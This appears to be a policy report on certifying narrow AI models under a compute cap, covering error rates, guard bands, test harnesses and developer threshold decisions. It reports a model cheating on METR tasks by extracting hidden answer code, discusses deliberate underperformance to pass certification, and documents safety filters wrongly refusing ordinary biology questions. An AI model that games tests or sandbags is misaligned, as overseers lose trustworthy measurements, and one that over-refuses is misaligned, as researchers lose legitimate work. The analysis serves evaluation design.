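D is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, N is the number of people who have it, and YLD is years lived with disability, weighted by how severe the symptoms are. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that, before its trial, a drug is as likely to work as not. They then look for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, including harm to trial patients who take a bad drug and to everyone who waits for a good one.

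| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Under the certifier's rule, a drug for pancreatic cancer is worth approving unless the chance that it doesn't work exceeds L_R / (L_C + L_R), which is 0.71 / 0.78, or 91%. For prostate cancer, the limit is about 42%. A certifying authority that sets its limit at 1% treats a false certificate as far worse relative to a refusal than approving a useless drug is relative to rejecting a useful one, for either group of patients.

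The same calculation can start with a threshold and find the relative harms that would justify it. Montazerhodjat and Lo show that a trial with the standard 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of detecting a working drug would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 they studied. A critic could analyze a certification authority's test in the same way. The test in the first group certifies about 180 narrow models for every general one, so an authority that accepts this result treats a false certificate as no worse than about 180 wrongful refusals. The authority can then justify that ratio or change the test.

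A certifier has much less data for such a calculation. Drug regulators can estimate both losses from records of death and illness, and most of the harm from a bad drug falls on people who take it. Nobody has comparable records for falsely certified models, which could harm people who never used them. The drug analysis is therefore a better guide to method than to any particular error rate. For example, the limit should still vary with the stakes. Wrongly refusing a vaccine-design tool is a greater loss than wrongly refusing a program for targeting advertisements, although the vaccine tool may also do more harm if wrongly certified.

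### Which scientific models a cap would affect

A cap at 10^24 FLOP would affect only a few of today's scientific models. The best-known scientific model, AlphaFold 2, is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. More than 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold, according to the company. Training AlphaFold 2 took 128 cores of Google's chips about 11 days, which comes to less than 10^22 FLOP even at the chips' top speed, so its developers would not have needed approval under the MIRI draft.

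Newer biological models are much larger. The largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest version of Evo 2, a model that the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025 to read and write DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. That is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter.

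| Model | Training FLOP | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |
| Evo 2, largest version | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |

AlphaFold's popularity shows how valuable a narrow model can be, but a cap would not have blocked it. A cap would instead restrict the successors of ESM3 and Evo 2, whose value is harder to estimate. Their developers could train smaller models under the cap, so the loss from refusing certification is the difference in value between the large model and the best one they could still build. If a laboratory's protein model is only slightly worse as a result, it loses much less than if it could not do the work at all.

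Scientific models were also a small minority of the models Epoch AI counted near the cap. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models with confirmed training above 10^23 FLOP, of which 69 were language models, including some protein-sequence models. Only seven had trained on neither language nor text. Most of the 81 would never be submitted for a narrow-model certificate, but many companies could adapt one of the language models and submit it. This is a reason to expect general models to make up well over 5% of applications, unless applying is costly for their developers.

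MIRI's rules on algorithms could block further work. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, MIRI expects inspectors to allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Evo 2 used a new network design that let it process very long stretches of DNA. A future model with a similar innovation might be small enough to get approval and still break the research rules. An inspector would have to decide whether a better method for reading DNA would also help build general AI.

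### What researchers said about Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a general model, but its case shows how researchers react when they lose access to a capable model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with filters that passed most biology questions to an older, weaker model. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order over national security concerns. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone, as Scientific American reported. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, and users complained that it still blocked biology, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026).

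Scientists in these reports complain more about the filters than the withdrawal. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, found at launch that Fable 5 would not answer any of his questions. "I can't even say the word 'cancer'", he said in Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. He suspected that the biology in his chat history had triggered the filter. When the model returned in July, he posted that it had refused to list ten unanswered questions in cancer research.

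*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June, found that Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. The test used 15 questions from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, the subject it was presumably meant to guard. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The sample is small and the test informal, but the results are consistent with what users were reporting.

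Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It adds that legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. For example, researchers developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating components of snake venom that cause blood pressure to crash. On 7 August Anthropic introduced a new filter that, in the company's own tests, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The new filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

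The large reduction suggests that many of the original refusals did little for safety. A more precise filter reduced wrongful refusals without an equal increase in missed dangerous requests, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. But Anthropic did not report how many dangerous requests each version let through, so outsiders can't tell whether the newer version missed more of them.

None of these accounts measures how much research the filters or the withdrawal delayed, and the researchers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Scientists protested about Fable 5 because they could see what they were missing. If an authority refuses to let a model be trained, nobody knows what discoveries it would have led to, while the harm from a false certificate may be very public. An authority that responds to blame will therefore tend to refuse too often, which is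 another reason to write down the loss ratio in advance.

### Whether a false certificate can be undone

An authority can reverse a wrongful refusal by testing the model again. The loss is then the value of the work blocked during the months between tests, though the harm is permanent for patients who die waiting for a treatment. Whether the authority can reverse a false certificate depends mainly on who holds the model's weights, the values it learned in training.

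A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but anything the model has already produced, such as a toxin design, remains in circulation. Nobody can recall published weights. Publication is common at this scale. Rahman and colleagues found that anyone could download 38 of the 81 models in their dataset. Weights can also leak when a developer restricts access to them. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA weights only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week.

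If MIRI is right that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain, even on the developer's own servers, it could cause irreversible loss before the authority makes a decision.

Estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, the largest possible loss, differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, was 0.38%. These estimates are old and cover the danger from all AI. The risk added by a single false certificate is much smaller and even less certain.

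The disagreement is still large enough to change whether the test is good enough. Suppose the ratio of 99 to 1 is based on the superforecasters' estimate, and the loss grows in proportion to the estimated chance of extinction. Using the experts' estimate would raise the ratio to about 780 to 1 and lower the limit from 1% to 0.13%, so the test would no longer be good enough even for the group with 5% general models. If the 99 to 1 ratio is instead based on the experts' estimate, using the superforecasters' estimate would raise the limit to about 7%, and the test would be good enough for both groups.

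The loss from a false certificate also depends on the size of the model. When MIRI proposed its limits, it did not think the frontier models of the time posed the danger it was worried about, though their developers had used far more than 10^24 FLOP to train them. A falsely certified general model of about Evo 2's size is therefore unlikely to be the superintelligence that MIRI fears, at least until algorithms improve. One with a hundred times the training computation could be much more dangerous. The authority could reasonably use a lower loss ratio just above the cap and a higher one for the largest runs. It would need a separate ratio for hazard ceilings, because even a small biological model can be dangerous.

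### The dispute over precaution

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe, and it accepts that a limit set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. It still favours a low limit of 10^24 FLOP as a precaution, and admits that even this is a gamble, since that much compute might be enough to train superintelligence.

In the decision rule, this amounts to a very high but finite ratio of the loss from a false certificate to the loss from blocked work. If the loss from a false certificate were infinite, no test could justify certification, because every test misses something. The carve-outs in MIRI's draft show that MIRI accepts some risk in return for useful work. It has not said how much risk it accepts, and an applicant could fairly ask.

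*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written by Maldonado and published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticizes strict limits on computation in laws on frontier models, rather than in a halt. Maldonado argues that a definition that covers too many models acts as a tax, because developers of harmless models must pay for audits and reports. Her objection is stronger against a training cap, which would stop those models altogether. But she is equally concerned about models that escape the definition. Developers can use a large model to train a smaller one that inherits much of its ability (distillation), and the smaller one may fall below any limit on computation.

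Maldonado wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That definition would help at the final test, where a certifier also needs to know which capabilities matter, but not when officials are deciding whether to let a training run begin. This criticism therefore does not refute MIRI's case for counting computation first.

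Another objection is that blocking a model achieves little if others soon match it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier made this point about Fable 5 in an article that the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) summarises. He assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. If so, refusing one model causes only a short delay, and L_C is smaller than it looks. The argument is sound for an order against a single company, but a training cap would also bind its competitors. Under a cap, the argument would apply only to abilities that models already in legal use provide, or to countries outside the agreement.

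Some critics also doubt the motives behind restrictions. At launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 less useful for advanced AI development without telling users when the limits applied. According to Fortune (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that this strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told Mint that the backlash had "led to a lot of justified anger". A public authority has less to gain from blocking a competitor than a company does, but existing AI companies might lobby it to refuse newcomers. Publishing the reasons for each refusal and letting applicants appeal would make that harder.

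Precaution can also count in favour of certifying. If the refused model would have helped design vaccines, the refusal leaves people more exposed to the next pandemic, natural or deliberate. That loss belongs in L_R, and it could be catastrophic too. The authority can't settle such a case by appealing to caution alone, because either decision could lead to disaster. It has to compare how likely each disaster is and how much this model would affect it.

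### Certificates with conditions

The rule so far allows only a full certificate or a refusal. An authority could also issue a certificate that requires the developer to check who the users are, keep records of use, report any further training and keep the weights on servers that inspectors can visit. Approved scientists could then use the model, and if it turned out to be general, the authority could find out sooner than under a full certificate and have it switched off.

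Let a be the share of L_C that remains under the conditions, and b the share of L_R that remains because the conditions slow or exclude legitimate work. The expected loss is

p · a · L_C + (1 − p) · b · L_R

Suppose the conditions remove 90% of the harm from a false certificate (a = 0.1) and cost a narrow model 20% of its value (b = 0.2). With the ratio still at 99 to 1, a full certificate is best if the chance that the model is general is below about 0.2%, and refusal is best if it is above about 7.5%. A conditional certificate is best anywhere in between, which includes both groups of models that passed the test. The total losses, counted in wrongful refusals, show how much difference this makes:

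| Policy | 5% general | 20% general |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 950 | 800 |
| Full certificate for every model that passes | 543 | 2,020 |
| Good conditions (a = 0.1, b = 0.2) | 278 | 390 |
| Poor conditions (a = 0.5, b = 0.6) | 837 | 1,486 |

With the invented figures used here, good conditions are better than either simple policy in both groups. Poor conditions, which stop only half the harm and remove 60% of narrow models' value, are worse than full certificates in the first group and worse than refusing everyone in the second. The case for conditional certificates therefore depends on how well the conditions work.

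AI companies have begun to try similar arrangements with their general models. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals more freedom to use its models for biology. Researchers can also apply through the program for the advanced capabilities of Anthropic's latest restricted model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

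These programmes also show how conditions can exclude people. OpenAI limits its programme to institutions that have service agreements with it. In June, the day after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic promised biologists wider access, but two months later it had not made the model usable for professional biology. In a later announcement of support for scientists, it said that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists. Other researchers in biology and chemistry would stay on its weaker models, so a conditional certificate would have been little better for them than a refusal.

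Conditions are also harder to reconcile with open science. The Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights and code so that any laboratory could study and adapt the model. A certificate that required supervised servers would forbid such publication. To reduce the risk of misuse, the institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. An authority could make that a condition of an open release, but anyone with the weights and enough skill could later train the model on those viruses. The authority could instead keep the weights under supervision for the first year while outside researchers test the model, and allow publication if they find nothing alarming. Scientists would wait a year for their own copy, but the authority would know more about the model before deciding on a release that can't be undone.

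## Allowing for measurement error and hidden ability

A certifying authority can only estimate a model's ability from its score on a sample of questions, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The chemistry assistant scored 27% in reasoning, below the ceiling of 30%. Whether 27% is low enough depends on how many questions the assistant answered, how similar they were and the conditions under which it was tested.

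### The error from sampling questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar ones. The true score is the share of the whole pool that the model would answer correctly. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true score. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

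where s is the score and n the number of questions. If the assistant answered 400 questions, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points. An authority that wants to be 95% sure that the true score lies below some bound adds 1.645 standard errors:

upper bound = s + 1.645 · SE

The upper bound is about 30.7%, which is above the ceiling, so the assistant gets no certificate. If it had scored the same 27% on 1,600 questions, the standard error would have been 1.1 points and the upper bound about 28.8%, so the assistant would have passed. About 600 questions would have been just enough to pass at that score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

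### Guard bands

Inspectors of physical goods have the same problem, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes a guide to it, known as JCGM 106. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) distinguishes the limit on an item's true value from the limit on its measured value. The space between the two is the guard band. If T is the upper limit on the true value, y the measured value and u its standard error, the chance that the item really is within the limit is

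P = Φ((T − y) / u)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula assumes that the inspector knew almost nothing about the item beforehand. For the chemistry assistant it gives 91% with 400 questions and 99.7% with 1,600.

Without a guard band, an item measured exactly at the limit is as likely to be over it as under it. A common industrial rule sets the guard band at two standard errors, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting any given item to 2.3%. At 95% confidence, the certifier's band is a little narrower. To pass, the assistant may get at most 105 of 400 questions right (26.25%), or 450 of 1,600 (28.1%).

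The table shows how often models with different true scores would get a certificate under a 30% ceiling:

| True score | 400 questions, no guard band | 400 questions, guard band | 1,600 questions, guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 27% | 92% | 39% | 85% |
| 31% | 35% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 33% | 11% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |

With 400 questions, the guard band nearly eliminates false certificates for models at 31%, but it also fails three in five models at 27%, which should pass. The longer test makes fewer errors of both kinds.

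OIML illustrates the same trade-off with a factory that makes resistors, of which 10 in every 100 are out of tolerance. With a narrow guard band on each side of the permitted range, the factory accepts 84 resistors, only one of them bad, and rejects 16, of which 7 are good. The factory can afford to lose good resistors because they are cheap, but a refused applicant may have spent years on its model.

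A guard band can also favour the person under inspection. In another of OIML's examples, police use a radar with a 2% standard error and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, so they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. This gives someone accused of an offence the benefit of the doubt. A certifier sets the guard band against the applicant instead, because the applicant is asking for an exemption and has to show that the model qualifies.

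The width of the band should depend on how much worse a false certificate is than a wrongful refusal. If it is 99 times as bad, the authority needs 99% confidence. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 2.33, and the assistant would need about 1,200 questions to pass with a score of 27%.

The authority usually knows something about the applicant before the test, and OIML's method can include it. The best estimate becomes an average of the earlier estimate and the new measurement, each weighted by the inverse square of its standard error. Suppose other chemistry assistants built on the same general model have true scores that average 40% in reasoning, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 400 questions, the best estimate for this assistant is 29.1% instead of 27%, and the chance that it is within the ceiling falls from 91% to 66%. An applicant may think it unfair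 to be judged partly by other companies' models. The authority can avoid this objection by asking more questions, so that the new measurement outweighs the earlier estimate.

### Questions that come in groups

These calculations assume that each question is an independent draw, and many tests break that assumption. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get most of them wrong together. Miller corrects for this by adding up how far questions in the same group rise and fall together:

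SE(grouped) = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. If scores within a group are uncorrelated, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary formula holds. If the model always gets a group's questions all right or all wrong, each group counts as one question.

Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models on three public tests:

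| Test | Questions | Groups | Corrected error, as a multiple of the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |

If the assistant's 1,600 reasoning questions were as closely related as those in MGSM, its upper bound would be 30.4% and it would fail after all. The questions would give only as much precision as about 450 independent ones, or about 170 at the DROP ratio. An authority that lengthens a test by rewording old questions therefore gains much less precision than it would by adding the same number of independent questions. It should publish the number of groups of related questions beside the total number of questions, as Miller recommends.

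### When the ceiling is also a measurement

If the ceiling is the score of a preserved reference model, it has a sampling error too. Suppose the reference model scored 30% on the same 400 questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which is 3.2 points here. The assistant would have to score more than 5 points below the reference model, whereas a fixed ceiling of 30% needed a gap of only 3.7 points.

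Comparing the two models question by question recovers most of this loss. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so part of the chance variation from the selection of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the required gap shrinks back to about 3.7 points. This is a reason to keep the reference model in working order and run it on every new test, because a published average doesn't show which questions the model got right.

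Two models with close true scores are hard to tell apart. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

### The cost of many ceilings

Setting a separate ceiling for each domain has a cost, because every extra ceiling gives a narrow model another chance to fail by bad luck. If ten independent tests each wrongly fail a narrow model 5% of the time, the chance that it fails at least one is

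1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In practice, the results of different tests are related, since a model that does well in reasoning usually does well in mathematics too. The share of narrow models refused would then be between 5% and 40%.

The loss can be far worse for a model near the ceilings. One with a true score of 25% in all ten domains would pass each 400-question test 74% of the time, but all ten only about 5% of the time. With 1,600 questions per domain, it would pass all ten 98% of the time.

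Statisticians who run many tests at once often make each one stricter to reduce false discoveries. A certifier that requires a pass in every domain doesn't need to do this. A model that exceeds the ceiling in any domain must still pass that domain's test to be certified, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. Extra tests only increase the chance of wrongly refusing a model that is within every ceiling.

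The authority could make each test more lenient, so that each wrongly failed a narrow model only 0.5% of the time and the ten together did so about 5% of the time. But unless it also lengthened the tests, general models would pass more often. It can also drop ceilings that duplicate one another. If the mathematics and logical reasoning tests almost always give the same result, one of them mostly adds noise.

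### Longer tests, retests and a third verdict

The test can be shorter for models whose true scores are further below the ceiling. To have a 90% chance of passing under the 30% ceiling, a model needs about 160 questions if its true score is 20%, and almost 2,000 if its true score is 27%. Most weather or protein models with a text interface would be far below the ceiling, so a short test would be enough for them.

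Asking the same questions again is easier than writing new ones, but it helps less. Repetition averages out any variation in a model's answers to the same question, but it doesn't reduce the error from the chance selection of questions. In an example where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller finds that asking each one four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the same proportions held for the chemistry assistant, 400 questions asked four times each would give an upper bound of 29.6%, compared with 28.8% for 1,600 different questions.

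Testers can also make the answers more consistent by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against this because it can change the score. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 40% of the time would get it wrong every time at the lowest setting. An applicant who wants a low score could propose lowering the temperature on the grounds that it makes the results more reliable.

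Retests are more dangerous if the applicant can choose which result counts. A general model just above the ceiling has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so ten attempts would give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The authority should therefore pool the results of all attempts on the same version of a model, including any that the developer abandons halfway.

OIML's guide mostly deals with two verdicts, but it acknowledges that an inspector may also decide to measure again. It labels a result whose range of likely values crosses the limit "conformity cannot be decided". A certifier could adopt this as a third verdict. It would certify a model when the upper bound is at or below the ceiling, refuse when the lower bound is above it, and otherwise call the case undecided:

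| Verdict | Correct answers out of 400 | Correct answers out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Certify | 105 or fewer | 450 or fewer |
| Undecided | 106–135 | 451–510 |
| Refuse | 136 or more | 511 or more |

The chemistry assistant's result of 108 correct answers out of 400 would be undecided. The authority could then set 1,200 new questions and pool the results, and the assistant would pass if it still scored 27% overall. Checking the results twice gives the assistant two chances to pass by luck. A simple precaution is to allow a 2.5% chance of error at each check instead of 5%, which raises the final upper bound to 29.2%, still below the ceiling.

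A model with an undecided result should by default have no certificate until the result is settled, since otherwise a developer could profit from producing ambiguous results. A conditional certificate lasting a few months may still be appropriate for a valuable scientific model. AI developers have often treated an undecided result as if the model had crossed the threshold. Certifiers benefit from keeping "undecided" as a third verdict because applicants then know that more evidence could change the outcome, whereas a plain refusal doesn't distinguish a model at 27% from one at 60%.

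### Test conditions can matter more than the sample

All these formulas describe random sampling error. OIML's guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected every known systematic error, such as a scale that always reads low. Tests of AI models are far from meeting that assumption.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into this in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

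| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based that judgment on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

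An authority with a ceiling of 24 hours would be undecided if it counted cheating as failure. If it used only the central estimates, it would certify the model when cheating counted as failure and refuse it under the other two treatments. METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure makes sense when developers want high scores, because it denies them credit for exploiting a faulty test. For a certifier, the practice is dangerous because it understates the ability of a model that can break into the test software, which takes considerable programming skill. But counting every such attempt as a success would overstate the ability of a weak model that came across an unprotected answer file. The authority should leave the case undecided until it has repaired the task and run it again.

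Even without such a complication, the range around an estimate can be very wide. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If the ceiling were anywhere in that range, the result would not settle whether the model passed.

The software around a model can change a score just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports results with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the model and the game. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score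 was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Those two results come from different reasoning settings, which control how much computation the model spends on its answers, but the gap is just as striking at equal settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

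With the Standard harness at the low setting, one of the most capable general models would have been certified as narrow under a 30% ceiling. Adding more puzzles would not have corrected this mistake. The adapter also cost less, about $17,300 for the maximum setting compared with $26,100, so an outsider would have had good reason to use it.

OpenAI had noticed the problem two months before ARC Prize tested Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled the company. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's software. OpenAI looked for the cause because it wanted a higher score, whereas a certifying authority would have to pay people to look for such problems.

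Reports of such results often omit the test conditions. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, that used the adapter for one score and the Standard harness for the other. TNW admits that it had printed the comparison itself. A regulator that based its ceiling on published scores could make the same mistake.

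Question format matters too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, and that a score in one format does not predict the size of the gap. These figures describe how safely models behave, so they don't apply directly to tests of ability. But even a gap of about 5 points would exceed the assistant's guard band, and testing in both formats is an easy precaution.

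ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. A certifier needs equal terms when it compares an applicant with a reference model, but to rule out general ability it needs the conditions under which the applicant performs best. It should try several harnesses, reasoning settings and question formats, and judge the model by its best result. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high, so the certifier would wrongly refuse some models. It can avoid this by choosing the best conditions on one set of questions and taking the official score from another.

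### A margin for later improvement

A certificate based on the best current methods can still be out of date within a year, because users find ways to get more from a model after training ends. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed methods such as teaching a model to use tools, giving it worked examples, and having it produce many answers and pick the best. For each method, they estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement.

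Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computation to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation.

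Fine-tuning for these methods typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is less than 10^22 FLOP, which falls within the MIRI draft's exemption for small training runs.

Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains apply only to one kind of task, and nobody knew how far they would add up when users combined them. The models they studied are also several generations old. The estimates are better evidence that a margin is needed than of how large it should be.

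More recent evidence suggests that these gains have become more important. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computation when it answers. The effect can be large. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum without any further training, although it scored higher with no reasoning than at the low setting. In a third harness, which let Astra run its own code, it wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games.

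Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures begin at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. For a certifier, this is a second margin on top of the guard band:

best score + sampling margin + improvement margin ≤ ceiling

A longer test shrinks the sampling margin but not the improvement margin, which the authority has to estimate by trying to improve the model. Suppose its staff fine-tune the chemistry assistant on general reasoning for a week, using less computation than would need approval, and the assistant's score rises by 4 points. The improvement margin should then be at least 4 points, since other people may have more time or better ideas. With 1,600 questions, the highest passing score would be about 24%, so the assistant would fail with a score of 27%.

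A margin of this size will exclude some useful models, so it should vary with the applicant's plans. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and agrees to a new test after any further training, the authority needs to allow mainly for better prompts and tools. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model at any later time, so the margin should be wider. A weather model may need almost no margin.

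The authority could also make the allowance by judgement instead of calculation. METR's assessment of GPT-5-Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, covered "further incremental development" of similar models as well as the model itself. This spares a developer a full new assessment after every small change, but it depends on agreement about which changes are small.

Neither margin accounts for a model that underperforms on purpose. Extra questions would only give a more precise estimate of a misleading score, and the authority can't calculate from the scores how many points to add. It needs evidence from outside the test that the low score is real. For a weather model that never saw any text, the training data provide that evidence. For the chemistry assistant, the best available check is a comparison with the general model it was built from. If that model scored 55% in reasoning and the assistant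 scores 27%, the authority should use the 55% until the developer can explain the drop.

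## How developers decide whether a threshold has been crossed

AI developers regularly make a decision much like a certifier's about their own most capable models. Their safety frameworks describe dangerous levels of ability in words, and before a major release, each developer has to decide from imperfect tests whether the new model has reached one. It publishes its reasoning in a system card, a report released with the model, or in a separate risk report.

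Crossing a threshold rarely stops a release. Anthropic built its policy on "if-then" commitments, which require the company to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to release a model that reaches the "High" level once safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development.

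### How a worded threshold becomes a decision

The wording of thresholds leaves a lot to judgement. For automated AI research, Anthropic's February 2026 policy referred to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later clarified that this means doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. Nobody can observe how fast capabilities would have improved without the model, so the company has to estimate it.

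OpenAI considers a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and build working attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what standard a "hardened" system must meet.

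In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model crosses the first threshold for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. To apply this threshold, the company has to judge who these people are, how much the model helps them and how often they would succeed.

The three companies test models against these definitions in different ways. OpenAI relies heavily on scores, which it compares with "indicative thresholds" often set at the level of a strong human expert. Many of its tests are rule-out tests, which are easier than the dangerous task itself, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind sets early-warning scores below the threshold to give itself time to prepare. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning score for weapons,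 and it added safeguards while it studied whether the model had crossed the threshold itself.

Anthropic has come to depend more on written argument. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company uses eight claims to assess misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The first is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic weighs these claims to judge the overall risk, and includes a review of this assessment by its own model, Claude.

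Each developer makes the final decision about its own model. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to senior management. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

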